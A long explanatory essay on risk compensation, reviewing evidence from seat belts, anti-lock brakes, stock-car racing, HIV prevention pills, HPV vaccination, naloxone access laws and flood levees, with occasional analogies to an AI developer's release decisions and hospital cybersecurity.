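More people died, both inside and outside cars, where more people wore belts, but this does not by itself show that belts caused deaths, because people may buckle up when the roads are dangerous. To address this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as bad weather, and counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. This method works if the timing of the laws was unrelated to trends in deaths. They argue that the timing depended mainly on politics, such as whether a governor had filled the legislative session with gun control or taxes.

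After both steps, belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and that an increase from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000. They also found no significant effect on pedestrian deaths alone, or on the number of accidents in 17 states over six years, although the police record accidents much less consistently than deaths.

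An effect that is not statistically significant may still not be zero. In one version of the analysis, dividing the estimate for people outside cars by the estimate for people inside gives roughly 13 extra deaths outside for every 100 lives saved inside, with the usual margin of error running from about 13 fewer deaths to 40 more. Another version, which uses percentage changes, suggests slightly fewer deaths outside. The data fit poorly with a full offset but are consistent with a moderate one.

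The federal government had predicted that the same increase in belt use would save 5,536 lives, roughly twice Cohen and Einav's estimate or more. Cohen and Einav attribute the difference to measurement rather than to an offset of more than half the predicted benefit. The government had inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, which gave a different figure from the one observers recorded at the roadside.

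One of their results does look like risk compensation. In the percentage version, deaths outside cars rose by almost 9% in states whose first seat belt law was a primary law, which lets the police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Under a secondary law, the police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. The increase disappeared in the other version of the analysis, and Cohen and Einav thought it came from some other factor that they could not identify.

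Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the study in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, adding 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved from a secondary law to a primary one. They also used newer statistical methods, since the older ones can give misleading estimates when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. The benefit of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. In the main results, neither kind of law had a detectable effect on deaths outside cars, and the puzzling increase under primary laws was no longer statistically significant with data through 2019.

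However, a few of Anderson and colleagues' checks suggest the opposite. When they gave populous states more weight, moving from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis, which they describe as consistent with riskier driving. With so many versions, one or two would probably show an increase by chance, but three similar results should count as some evidence.

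Observations of drivers also suggest that the response to belts is small. When Newfoundland began to enforce a belt law, use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers recorded drivers' speeds, following distances, and how they behaved at amber lights and when turning across traffic. These changed much as they did in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways. After reviewing this kind of evidence, Evans estimated the offset for compulsory belts at between 10% and minus 20%. A negative offset means that belts work better than engineers expect, perhaps because fastening one reminds the driver that crashes happen.

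### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Drivers seem to respond more to better brakes. In 1938, James Gibson and Laurence Crooks argued that more efficient brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin as before.

Anti-lock brakes let researchers test risk compensation on real roads. When a driver brakes hard, ordinary brakes can lock the wheels, and the car then slides and won't steer. Anti-lock brakes use electronics to keep the wheels turning, so the driver can still steer and the car generally stops in a shorter distance. In German track tests with two otherwise similar cars, the one with anti-lock brakes stopped sooner and avoided obstacles better. A forecast based on past crashes suggested that severe crashes in Germany would fall by 10 to 15% if every car had them.

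Insurance records seemed to contradict this, because cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them. But reckless drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes. Researchers in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without them, so any difference in recklessness between the two groups should have been due to chance. The study, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl report in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested a prediction from Wilde's thermostat theory that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run.

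The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. They found fewer accidents of some types and more of others, but no change in the total. In 1985 and 1986 they also gathered data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes, and identified six ways drivers compensated. Some drivers paid less attention because they felt safer. Others overestimated how much the brakes would help in certain conditions. Evans mentions snow and ice, where drivers relaxed more than the brakes justified.

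The offset in Munich was full when measured by the number of accidents but only partial when measured by harm, because the accidents that the brakes seemed to encourage were less severe than those they prevented. This is the best-designed of the road studies here, but we shouldn't read too much into the lack of change in total accidents. As Evans points out, no study can prove that a measure has no effect, only that the effect is smaller than some amount. Taxi drivers may also compensate more than other people, since finishing one trip sooner lets them start earning on the next.

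Evans explains the difference between belts and brakes by arguing that drivers react much more to the chance of something unpleasant than to how bad it would be. A belt matters only in a serious crash, which most drivers never expect, while brakes change how the car feels on every trip. He compares this with speeding, where the prospect of a $20 fine slows drivers more than the danger of dying. His other examples mostly fit. Swedish drivers took a curve faster with studded tires than without, though they kept a larger margin against skidding. In crashes between two small cars, a driver was 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed as in crashes between two large ones. Yet relative to the number of cars on the road, crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths than crashes between large cars, because small cars crashed much less often. However, drivers were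 not randomly assigned to their cars, and people who like to drive fast may prefer large ones.

### Stock-car racing

Economists have looked for risk compensation in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, because slightly more speed may win a driver the race, a much larger gain than a commuter gets from arriving two minutes early, and because outsiders can count every crash.

Sobel and Nesbit found in 2007 that NASCAR drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. In 2010, Pope and Tollison studied a NASCAR rule requiring drivers to wear a restraint that stops the head from snapping forward in a crash. The Fraser Institute quotes their study as saying that the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while increasing the number of accidents per race.

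The restraint neither prevents nor causes crashes, so the natural explanation for the extra accidents is that drivers took more risks because crashing had become much less dangerous to them. That makes racing stronger evidence than seat belts that protection can encourage risk-taking. Measured by serious injuries to drivers, the restraint still delivered almost all the benefit anyone could have hoped for, so the offset was small.

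Spectators and pit crews did not wear the restraint. *Stronger road safety laws kill more pedestrians*, a post on the economics blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, says that a major NASCAR safety rule increased the risk to them. The account is secondhand, but we would expect the risk to rise, because there were now more accidents and a car that left the track was as dangerous to a mechanic as before.

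Racing and ordinary driving may be too different for figures from one to apply to the other. Evans calculated that drivers in the Indianapolis 500, a different kind of race, had died at 1,400 times the average rate per mile on American roads, a rate that would kill more than 30 million American drivers a year. He found it implausible that the same processes could govern both. In both, though, the response to a safety device depends on the reward for taking more risk. Fear of a crash is most of what stops a racer from going faster, so a restraint that removes much of that fear has a large effect. Most commuters are held back by traffic, speed limits and habit, which a seat belt doesn't change.

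The racing and Munich taxi results together suggest that people compensate more when taking extra risk is rewarded, though researchers have not compared the three groups directly. An AI company's situation is more like a racer's than a commuter's, since customers may switch to whichever company has the most capable model. Better defenses could bring a release forward quickly if concern about misuse is the main thing delaying it, but they will make much less difference if the company is waiting for computing power or has not finished the model.

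### Who gains and who pays

Economists don't always regard a full offset as a failure. A post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) argues that policy should weigh safety against people's desire to drive quickly so that they can see friends and family more often, rather than aim to minimize deaths from cars. In the LibreTexts example, the driver's risk of an accident is still 50% after the car improves, but the driver's satisfaction has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. A government that looked only at accidents would conclude that the safety features had achieved nothing, although the driver would pay to keep them.

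This argument assumes that drivers know how much safety they are giving up. A Munich taxi driver who overestimated how well anti-lock brakes work on ice gave up more safety for speed than he would have knowingly accepted. Evans doubts that ordinary drivers make this trade either. He finds it hard to believe that a drunk driver speeds up late at night to get home at 1:42 instead of 1:45. He also mentions a survey in Kuwait one August, in which 30% of the people in cars were just driving around to keep cool, so they had no reason to trade safety for time.

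Even when drivers judge the risk perfectly, the argument covers only the people who get something in return. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the street in front of the LibreTexts driver, and the danger to him rises in proportion to driving intensity. If the car gets a padded dashboard, intensity doubles and so does the pedestrian's risk. The driver gets a faster trip at no extra danger to himself, while the pedestrian faces more danger without being asked. If the car instead gets better brakes that halve the danger to pedestrians at any given intensity, intensity still doubles and his risk stays the same. The pedestrian gains nothing in either case, so we can't count the driver's satisfaction as proof that people in general are better off.

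Opponents of seat belt laws used to argue that people should be free to refuse a belt because doing so endangers nobody else. If Peltzman was right, wearing a belt does endanger others, because belted drivers speed up. The seat belt studies found little sign that this happens on a large scale.

Protection can also help people other than the buyer. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* (2013) used a large set of German accident data to study anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which helps keep a car from skidding. It found that these systems reduce the damage when another driver causes an accident. Buyers have little reason to pay for a benefit to other people, so without regulation too few cars would have the systems. A protection's net effect on third parties depends on how much it protects them directly and how much extra risk-taking it encourages.

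A government can use speed limits, fines and liability for injuries to make drivers take account of the people they endanger. These measures reduce what a driver gains by going faster in a safer car, and pedestrians keep more of the benefit. But a fine works only if the police can tell who was speeding. After a cyberattack, it may be hard to establish which model the attackers used, or whether they could have carried out the attack without it.

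In the earlier hospital example, hospitals that never installed the updates are in the same position as the pedestrians. The model released after the developer raised its threshold succeeded less often than the old model against updated hospitals, but against a hospital without the updates it succeeded in 16 of every 100 attempts, up from 10. If a developer sets its threshold by the average hospital, or by the best-protected ones, the others face a stronger attacker with no improvement in their defenses. These are likely to be small hospitals with little money for security, which had no say in the decision and may benefit little from the new model.

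## HIV prevention pills, HPV vaccination and naloxone

Road researchers mostly had to infer how people drove from crash records and roadside observations. Medical researchers often have better evidence, because they can ask people about their behavior and test them for disease. They have studied three protections that critics said would encourage risk-taking: a pill that prevents HIV infection, a vaccine against a virus that causes cancer, and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

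### A pill that prevents HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is antiviral medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Critics expected gay and bisexual men to use condoms less once PrEP made HIV seem less threatening. The first trials couldn't test this because participants didn't know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo, so they had no good reason to feel protected.

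*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports an English trial in which participants knew whether they were taking the HIV prevention pill. The trial enrolled 544 men at 13 sexual health clinics, all of whom had recently had anal sex without a condom. A computer randomly assigned about half to start a daily pill at once and the rest to wait a year. Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86% after allowing for how long each man took part. The waiting group also had some protection, because doctors gave its members 174 emergency courses of HIV drugs after possible exposures. In October 2014 the trial's steering committee recommended offering the pill to everyone who was still waiting.

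Some of the men do seem to have taken more risks. After a year, 21% of those with the pill reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous three months, compared with 12% of those without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their total number of partners. But about a quarter of the men who had filled in the first questionnaire didn't return the later one, and people may misreport their sex lives.

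None of the three infections in the pill group looks like a result of that extra risk, because none of the men seems to have been taking the pill when he was infected. One had probably caught the virus before his first tablet. Another had collected no tablets since enrolling, and the third had last collected a 90-day supply about nine months before he fell ill.

When a protection is highly effective, even a large increase in risk-taking can offset little of its benefit. PrEP can be more than 99% effective, according to a Danish study, *Questioning risk compensation*. Suppose 1,000 men would have 90 HIV infections a year without PrEP, about the rate in PROUD's waiting group. If they all took it reliably, they would have about one infection if their behavior otherwise stayed the same, and about two if they doubled their exposure. The doubled exposure would reduce the number of infections prevented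 from 89 to 88, or by roughly 1%.

The pill does not prevent gonorrhea, however. If the same men would otherwise have had 400 cases a year, doubling their exposure could bring the number close to 800. Antibiotics usually cure gonorrhea, whereas HIV requires treatment for life, so preventing HIV may still be worth the extra gonorrhea, but a study that counted only HIV would miss those cases. A developer that raises its release threshold because hospitals have patched their software could make the same mistake. The stronger model may also write more convincing scam letters, which the patches don't protect against.

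In PROUD, 57% of the men given the pill and 50% of the others were diagnosed with at least one bacterial infection such as gonorrhea, chlamydia or syphilis. But the men given the pill visited the clinic more often to collect it and had more tests while there. Once McCormack and colleagues allowed for this, the difference nearly vanished. The margin of error runs from 22% lower odds of an infection to 46% higher, so the trial rules out a large increase in these infections but not a moderate one. It also didn't track infections among the men's partners.

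A study of young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles, *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, dealt with the testing problem by screening everyone every six months, whether or not they were on the pill. While taking it, men reported sex without a condom with about 2.5 more partners per six months, but they caught gonorrhea and chlamydia no more often, possibly because they also got more tests outside the study, and prompt treatment leaves less time to pass an infection on. The men chose when to take the pill, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial about what caused the change in behavior. But it is good evidence that more risk-taking need not lead to more disease when people also get regular care.

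Elsewhere, behavior may not change. A randomized trial among sex workers in Senegal, *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, found no evidence that the pill reduced condom use, and its estimates for the women's last three clients suggested a slight increase. Health workers there told women on the pill to keep using condoms, which registered sex workers got for free. But *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research in West and Central Africa, describes a four-country study that linked greater use of the pill with more anal sex without a condom. Men who expect to have sex without condoms also have the most reason to ask for the pill, so the causation could run in either direction.

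### HPV vaccination

Human papillomavirus, or HPV, is the most common sexually transmitted infection and can cause several types of cancer. Some parents worried that vaccinating adolescents would encourage them to have sex. *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality* points out that this could happen only if a girl believed the vaccine protected her against sexually transmitted infections in general. Among the Ugandan girls in that study, neither vaccination nor their sense of sexual risk predicted when they intended to start having sex.

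The broadest recent evidence comes from a November 2025 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* concluded with moderate certainty that vaccination likely does not increase sexual activity. It used the rate of other sexually transmitted infections as a proxy for sexual activity, which avoids relying on teenagers to report their behavior honestly. Some of the individual studies were too small to show much. One compared 493 vaccinated girls with 905 unvaccinated ones and estimated that the vaccinated girls had 32% less chlamydia, but the margin of error ran from 94% less to almost eight times as much.

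Survey results are more mixed. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* surveyed girls aged 16 and 17 every six months for two years. About half of the 2,989 girls who answered the first questionnaire were still responding at the end. Vaccinated girls were somewhat more likely than unvaccinated girls to be sexually active, and the gap widened slightly over time. They were also less likely to use a condom with a steady partner, but reported slightly fewer partners overall.

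The vaccinated Dutch girls also drank more, used more contraception and lived in more urban areas, and the vaccine is unlikely to have caused any of these differences. They may have chosen the vaccine because they expected to need it. Groups that differ at the start can also drift further apart on their own, so the widening gap is only weak evidence of a response to the vaccine. In Michigan, *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut* (Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues, 2019) followed college-age men as well as women, because earlier work had covered only women and girls. It found neither more sexual activity nor an earlier start among the vaccinated.

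Even if vaccination did lead people to take more risks, the vaccine would probably lose little of its benefit. It is highly effective, so, as with PrEP, people would have to expose themselves far more to get the disease it targets as often as before. The harm would come mainly from infections that the vaccine doesn't cover, and the Cochrane review found no convincing increase in those.

Risk compensation after HPV vaccination is unsurprisingly hard to find. The traffic researcher Evans knew of no measurable reaction to safety changes that road users couldn't see, and the vaccine's protection is also hard to notice, because it is given at 11 against a cancer that might appear decades later.

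### Naloxone and the case against access laws

Naloxone blocks the effects of opioids such as heroin and can revive someone who has stopped breathing after an overdose. Someone else usually has to give it, as an injection or a nasal spray. American doctors traditionally prescribed it only to the patient at risk, which was little use to friends and relatives. From about 2010, states passed naloxone access laws, which made it easier for other people to get the drug and protected them from legal trouble for giving it. Maine's governor, Paul LePage, vetoed one such bill. According to a Cato Institute brief, he argued that it would encourage drug use.

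The best-known support for this worry is *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), by the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee. Moral hazard means taking more risks when protected from the consequences. Doleac and Mukherjee used the staggered timing of state laws, as the seat belt studies had, to compare cities with and without wider naloxone access, adjusting for earlier trends, police numbers and other drug policies.

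They estimated that the laws increased opioid-related emergency room visits by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%. Deaths did not change on average, but in the Midwest opioid deaths rose by 14%, and deaths involving fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, rose by 84%. Doleac told CNN (2018) that each use had become less likely to kill, but people were using opioids so much more that as many died as before. In the terms used for car safety, the increase in use fully offset the safety gain on average and more than offset it in the Midwest.

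However, the extra emergency room visits don't show that anyone took more risks. Suppose a city has 1,000 overdoses a year, of which 200 kill people at home and 800 end in the emergency room. If naloxone saves 100 of the people who would have died and they go to the emergency room, visits rise by 12.5% even though nobody used more drugs. Some survivors will overdose again later, adding more visits. Doleac and Mukherjee say they can't separate this effect from riskier behavior.

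So the argument for an offset rests mainly on the deaths. If more naloxone reached people who were overdosing, and just as many died, something must have canceled the benefit. That could be riskier drug use, or drugs becoming deadlier for unrelated reasons. Or the laws may have put little naloxone into anyone's hands.

In 2022 the two economists published a more cautious version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*. It still reported more emergency visits and theft, and "no net measurable reduction" in deaths. But Doleac and Mukherjee removed "moral hazard" from the title and concluded that naloxone has a clear and important role, though that role may be limited without other measures.

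### Why other studies found fewer deaths

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that between 1999 and 2014 naloxone access laws were associated with a 9 to 10% fall in opioid deaths. The fall seemed to come from the few states that had passed their laws before 2011. Doleac and Mukherjee think their estimates are more precise because they used monthly data for cities and counties instead of yearly data for states, and because they included 2015. The extra year matters a good deal because most states passed their laws in 2014 or later.

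The laws also varied in strength. RAND's *Allowing Pharmacists to Directly Dispense Opioid Antidote Can Sharply Cut Opioid Overdose* (2019) describes a study led by the economist Rahi Abouk that separated laws letting pharmacists supply naloxone directly to anyone from weaker ones. In states with the stronger laws, fatal overdoses fell by 27% in the second year and by 34% after that, while the weaker laws did little. Nonfatal emergency visits rose by 15% in the states with stronger laws, the same figure that Doleac and Mukherjee found for access laws in general. Doleac and Mukherjee, who found no change in deaths, suspected riskier drug use. Abouk's team said it couldn't tell whether the extra patients were people who would otherwise have died.

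Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, objected that passing a naloxone law doesn't mean people carry the drug, in a CNBC story that the Baltimore City Health Department reposted, *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018). Two of Abouk's co-authors later produced strong evidence for Wen's objection. *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) examined what happened when Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone can use without training, reached pharmacies in early 2016. Before then, a bystander generally had to fill a syringe from a vial and inject the right dose.

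They found that laws allowing pharmacists to dispense naloxone added only 1.4 prescriptions per 100,000 residents before Narcan arrived, and that Narcan's arrival added about nine in the same states. The early laws had no significant average effect on deaths from heroin and prescription opioids until Narcan came, and even then the fall was only marginally significant. Laws passed after Narcan's arrival were followed by a much clearer drop, of about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 people each quarter. Cocaine deaths, which naloxone shouldn't affect, didn't change, so a general improvement is less likely to explain the result.

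This weakens all the early estimates. A law that added one or two prescriptions per 100,000 people could hardly have saved many lives or tempted many people into heavier drug use. But people could also get naloxone outside pharmacies. A Baltimore city program went from giving out about 500 kits a year to more than 9,000 in 2016, after Maryland widened access. Doleac and Mukherjee had no such figures for most of the country, so they used Google searches for "naloxone", which rose by 7% but are a poor measure of whether anyone nearby had the drug when it was needed.

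Fentanyl complicates all of these studies. It is 10 to 20 times as strong as heroin, according to Peet and colleagues, and one dose of naloxone is often not enough to reverse an overdose. They found no reduction in deaths from synthetic opioids even with Narcan on sale. *Mini-review*, a 2025 review, reports that two studies with data from before 2014 found large falls in opioid deaths under access laws, while three with data extending into 2015 or 2016, as fentanyl spread, found no difference.

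If legislators hurried to widen access to naloxone where fentanyl was already killing people, deaths would rise after the laws passed even if naloxone saved lives. *Naloxone remains controversial to some, but here's why it shouldn't be*, an article in The Conversation, argues that data on fentanyl were too unreliable for Doleac and Mukherjee to control for its spread, so they had only inferred that naloxone encouraged fentanyl use. It adds that deaths kept rising in places such as New Hampshire, where few people had naloxone.

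States also often passed naloxone laws together with other drug laws. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) argues that this overlap can bias estimates and make them imprecise, and may explain why the results conflict. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from synthetic opioids, heroin and cocaine rose after states adopted a group of measures that included naloxone laws and restrictions on painkillers. It says the policies may have led people to switch to illegal drugs. Restricting painkillers is a more obvious cause of that change in behavior than supplying an antidote.

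Most recently, Alexeev (2026) concluded in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* that the two economists had misdated some of the laws, used Google data that nobody can verify, and made errors in their statistical tests. After correcting these problems, he found no increase in opioid-related emergency admissions. He told the harm-reduction magazine Filter, in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, that the result was "a very precise zero". According to the same article, hospital records were missing for some quarters in 15 states, and he could not reproduce the figures on theft and arrests.

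Alexeev's corrections remove much of the reason to believe that access laws caused a surge in drug use. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because his new estimates are of emergency admissions. They also fit poorly with the 15% increase Abouk's team found, although that figure was for the strongest laws only.

### What people who use opioids did

Researchers have also asked people directly, which avoids the problems with state laws. The 2023 study *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* followed people who inject drugs before and after they learned to use naloxone and got a supply of it. Participants didn't inject more often, take more sedatives or spend more of their time using drugs alone, according to the results quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Take-Home Naloxone Does Not Lead To Riskier Drug Use*. The study left out some relevant outcomes, such as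 fentanyl use. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, a research review by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, found no evidence of wider opioid use, according to AusDoc's *Review debunks take-home naloxone 'myth'*.

One reason may be that relying on naloxone is unpleasant and dangerous. In interviews reported in *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people revived with it described severe vomiting and pain, and one called it the worst pain he had ever felt. Everyone denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, though some thought that other people might. Such denials are weak evidence alone, but these agree with the records of how often people injected. A driver with better brakes can enjoy going faster, whereas someone who relies on naloxone has to overdose, hope that a companion is awake and has the drug, and then go through sudden withdrawal.

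Studies of places that handed out naloxone tend to find fewer deaths. A 2025 review, *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, describes a comparison of Massachusetts communities. Opioid death rates were 27% lower in communities that had trained a modest number of people to use naloxone than in those that had trained nobody, and 46% lower in those that had trained many. The comparison adjusted for population and drug use, but communities that organize such training may also do other things that reduce deaths. Taken with the Narcan results, it suggests that naloxone reduces deaths when it reaches people who use drugs it can reverse. The evidence doesn't rule out some extra risk-taking, but it gives little support to the claim that this canceled the whole benefit.

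### Measuring an offset

Behavior alone is not enough to calculate an offset. In Los Angeles, men had more partners without condoms but did not get gonorrhea more often. In the naloxone studies, the same increase in emergency visits accompanied flat deaths in some cases and falling deaths in others. A hospital that installs better monitoring software could have the same problem. It may record more attempted break-ins because it now notices them, and more failed ones because the software stops them. Neither number would show whether attackers had become bolder or patients were in more danger.

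Final harm alone isn't enough either, because measuring the offset also requires an estimate of the benefit expected if behavior hadn't changed. For PrEP, comparing the blinded trials, in which nobody knew they had protection, with PROUD, in which everyone did, can't isolate the offset, because infection counts don't separate changes in how careful men were from changes in how reliably they took the pill. PROUD found a larger reduction in HIV than any of the placebo trials, which would make the offset negative, as if knowing about the pill had made men more careful. The likelier explanation is that people take a pill more reliably when they know it isn't a dummy.

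The harm may also fall on people a study doesn't follow. Doleac and Mukherjee cite 2006 research by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, which found that better treatment for people who already had HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. A study of the patients' own health would have recorded only a success. Doctors have since learned that starting the drugs early makes most patients non-infectious, so the same kind of treatment can now also protect their partners.

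*Questioning risk compensation* uses the term "risk compensation" only for riskier behavior that completely cancels a reduction in risk, much as in Wilde's thermostat theory. By that definition, "no risk compensation" could be true even if riskier behavior canceled half of a protection's benefit.

A believable reason for people to take more risks is therefore only a start. The next step is to work out how much more risk they would have to take to cancel the protection:

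increase in exposure needed for a full offset = 1 ÷ (1 − effectiveness)

Exposure would have to rise 100-fold to cancel the protection from a pill that is 99% effective, which is hard to imagine. Weaker protection is much easier to cancel. If the 15% increase in emergency visits that Doleac and Mukherjee found had come entirely from extra overdoses, it would have been enough to keep deaths level even if the laws had made each overdose about 13% less likely to kill. Their theory was coherent and required only modest numbers, but that does not show that the 15% estimate was correct. The software updates in the hospital example halve the chance that an attempted break-in succeeds, so attackers would only have to try twice as often to cancel the benefit.

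## Flood walls and building on flood plains

A levee, a bank or wall along a river or coast, keeps ordinary floods off land that used to flood every few years. People and businesses then move in. When a rare flood comes over the top, or the levee breaks, the water does more damage than it would have done before there was a levee. Researchers call this the levee effect. People respond to levees more slowly than drivers respond to better brakes, and their response is harder to reverse because it consists mostly of building houses.

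### Gilbert White's account

In his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, the American geographer Gilbert White argued that flood works reduced the damage from minor floods but also drew people and property onto the flood plain. After some years without a flood, he argued, residents no longer prepared for one. His best-known line, "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man," appears in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD*.

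White returned to the subject in 1958 with five colleagues. Over the previous 21 years the United States had spent $4 billion to reduce flood danger, yet average annual losses were still rising, with no noticeable slowdown. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, a magazine account from the time, quotes their remark that the Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency in charge of the works, had reluctantly become "one of the major real estate developers in the country". Some builders moved onto the flood plain as soon as the Corps announced a project, before work began.

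Dunham's 1959 law review article, *Flood Control Via the Police Power*, reports that flood losses between 1928 and 1951 were 1.38 times those between 1903 and 1927, after adjusting for prices. Dunham took this as proof that the engineering had been ineffective, but it is weaker evidence than that because the country had more people and property in the later period. Losses could have risen by 38% with no levee effect, and they might have risen further without the dams and levees. Peltzman had the same difficulty with road deaths.

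### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose a town has $100 million of property on a flood plain. Each year there is a 10% chance of a moderate flood, which does $20 million of damage, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which destroys 60% of the property. The average loss is $2.6 million a year. The town then builds a wall that holds back moderate floods but not severe ones. If nobody builds anything new, the average loss falls to $0.6 million a year. But the land now looks safe, so more people want to live there.

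| | Property at risk | Average loss per year | Loss in a severe flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | $100 million | $2.6 million | $60 million |
| Wall, no new building | $100 million | $0.6 million | $60 million |
| Wall, property triples | $300 million | $1.8 million | $180 million |
| Wall, property grows fivefold | $500 million | $3.0 million | $300 million |

If property triples, the offset is 60%. The town loses less in an average year than it did without the wall, but three times as much in a severe flood. The average loss stays below its old level until property reaches about 4.3 times its original value, which is the figure the formula for HIV pills gives for a protection that is 77% effective. The loss in a severe flood exceeds its old level as soon as any new house is built.

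Whether the town should care more about the average loss or the worst loss depends on whether it could recover from the worst. A flood that destroys $180 million of property may also close the hospital, shops and schools at the same time, and some residents may never come back. If the closures and departures caused another $80 million of harm, the average loss would be $2.6 million again, so the wall would not have reduced it.

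There is a 60% chance that the town will go 50 years without a severe flood. Its records for that period would show no flood losses, and anyone who used them to measure the offset would conclude that there wasn't one.

Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, think this pattern is common. By getting better at coping with events that happen about once a century or more often, societies may become more vulnerable to rarer ones. Kates and colleagues give forest fires as another example. When firefighters quickly put out every small fire, dead wood builds up, and the fire that eventually escapes them is much larger.

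### What happened behind levees

People tend to build on land that levees protect. Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. They found that land behind levees urbanized substantially faster than unprotected land over the past four decades. The levees protected a large share of the people living on flood plains, but population growth "largely offset" the benefit. Floods now affect about as many people as they did in earlier decades without levees.

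Populations grew for many other reasons, and governments may build levees where they already expect a town to expand, so this growth is not necessarily risk compensation. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) tried to separate cause from effect in American neighborhoods between 1940 and 2010. The Flood Control Act of 1936 had begun the largest expansion of levees in the country's history. Ouazad and Kahn compared neighborhoods just inside and just outside the official edge of the protected area, assuming that the physical danger changes gradually there while the official status changes abruptly.

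House prices rose on the protected side under every method used. In one version, they were almost 15% higher by 1960 than in other neighborhoods in the same county, and about 9% higher in the long run. But much of the increase may be in the value of the land, which a flood doesn't destroy, so it isn't a good measure of how much more there is to lose. The results for population are less clear. Comparisons at the boundary suggest that protected neighborhoods became denser. In a broader comparison, they had more people and housing for about four decades, but fewer of both by 2000 and 2010.

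*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies, of which about 70% reported conclusive evidence that flood protection had increased risk. Only about 5% reported that the effect was absent or had been reduced by factors such as residents' own preparations, existing policies or awareness of the danger. Researchers are more likely to study places where they suspect the levee effect, so the 70% is not an estimate of how often it occurs. Fusinato and co-authors also object that 43% of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were exposed to flooding. Risk may not have grown if more people live behind a levee but are also better prepared.

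Heavy building on flood plains is not inevitable either. Miyuki Hino, an urban planning professor who worked on two studies of American flood plains, says in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) that there is a lot of building on them but "it's not as bad as you think", and that avoiding it is "doable". Her comments are about flood plains in general, not just those with levees.

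A levee can also make some buildings less safe even when nobody changes their behavior. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Sny Island levees on the Mississippi, which prevent about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farms. For up to a third of the houses behind them, and 22% of the commercial buildings, the risk of flood damage was higher than it would have been without levees, because levee failures do so much damage. The levees also push water elsewhere, and in the study's models the water in Hannibal, Missouri, was up to 8 feet deeper as a result. Someone who saw only the greater losses might blame them on new building.

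### New Orleans before Katrina

New Orleans had 27 major floods and hurricanes in its first 288 years. Kates and colleagues recount that after each one, the city rebuilt and often expanded, and people repaired the levees and often raised them. At one time the rule was to build 1 foot higher than the last high water.

Hurricane Betsy destroyed 27,000 houses in 1965. The levee system built afterward doubled the protected area, and new suburbs filled the added land. Planners had expected this development and counted its benefits when they justified the project. By 2005, about 437,000 people lived in a bowl between the Mississippi and Lake Pontchartrain, half of it below sea level.

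When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005, flood walls along three canals failed and water covered about 80% of the city. The storm killed an estimated 1,570 people in Louisiana, most of them from New Orleans, and cost the city $40 to 50 billion. Four months later, the city's population was 37% of what it had been before the storm. Burby (2006) concluded in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make dangerous areas safer.

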